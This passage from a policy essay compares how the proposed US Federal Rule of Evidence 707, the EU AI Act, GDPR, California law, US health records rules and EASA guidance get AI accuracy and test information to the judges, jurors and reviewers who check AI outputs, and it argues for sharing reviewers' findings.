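The proposed rule would exempt simple scientific instruments. The federal judiciary published it in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. On the usual timetable, it could not take effect before December 2027.

Rule 707 sets no minimum accuracy. Judges can already consider a known error rate when they assess expert methods. The committee's draft note also directs them to ask whether anyone has validated the AI process in circumstances like those of the case. If a party offers software's estimate of a car's speed from a blurred night-time video, a 95% success rate on clear daytime footage should carry little weight.

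The judge would need these facts to decide whether to admit the estimate, but the rule doesn't require anyone to tell them to the jury. The opposing party can do so if it has the money and access to test the software. But that party has no expert to cross-examine, because the rule applies only when the party offering the output has not called one. Jurors could reasonably but wrongly take the judge's decision to admit the estimate as a sign that it is probably right. An instruction giving the error rate and the test conditions would help them more.

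### From the organisation to the case

The table compares what each rule requires with what reaches the reviewer.

| Rule | Who informs whom | Test results required | What reaches the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider informs deployer in the instructions for use | Accuracy, metrics and known limits | Whatever the deployer passes on |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Provider designs the system for overseers; deployer trains them | None specified | The means to understand limits and override |
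| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisation informs the affected person | None specified | No specified information |
| California | Business informs the consumer, unless a qualified person decides | None specified | Enough knowledge to interpret the output |
| US health records | Software developer informs users in a written description | Validity and fairness, from outside data if available | A description the reviewer can open |
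| EASA guidance | Applicant informs the regulator in its certification evidence | Performance and stability within defined conditions | Training, and warnings during use |
| Proposed Rule 707 | Party informs the judge when offering the evidence | Evidence of reliability, with no set figure | For jurors, whatever the parties present |

Organisations and reviewers need different facts because they make different decisions. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between correcting single outputs (real-time oversight), looking for problems across many outputs (systemic oversight), and enforcing rules and contracts (compliance oversight). Knowing that a tool is 90% accurate may help a manager decide whether to buy it and a compliance officer decide whether the supplier has kept its contract. The experiments on stated accuracy suggest that this knowledge does little to help a referee decide whether the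 draft on the screen is wrong.

Somebody therefore has to translate the test results for the reviewer, but most of these rules don't assign that job to anyone. The provider knows the test but not the office's cases, and the office may have no one who can calculate a false discovery rate. Article 26 allows deployers to organise oversight as they see fit, so two offices with identical instructions could give their reviewers very different information.

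Reviewers also need to know what other reviewers have found. Deployers must monitor high-risk systems and, where relevant, inform the provider, but Article 26 doesn't require them to pass one reviewer's findings on to the others. Suppose 40 reviewers each check five drafts a day, one draft in 50 cites a repealed statute, and a reviewer notices half of those. A reviewer working alone would take 20 working days on average to first notice the fault. Together, the 40 would notice it about twice a day, so their office could warn everyone by the next morning.
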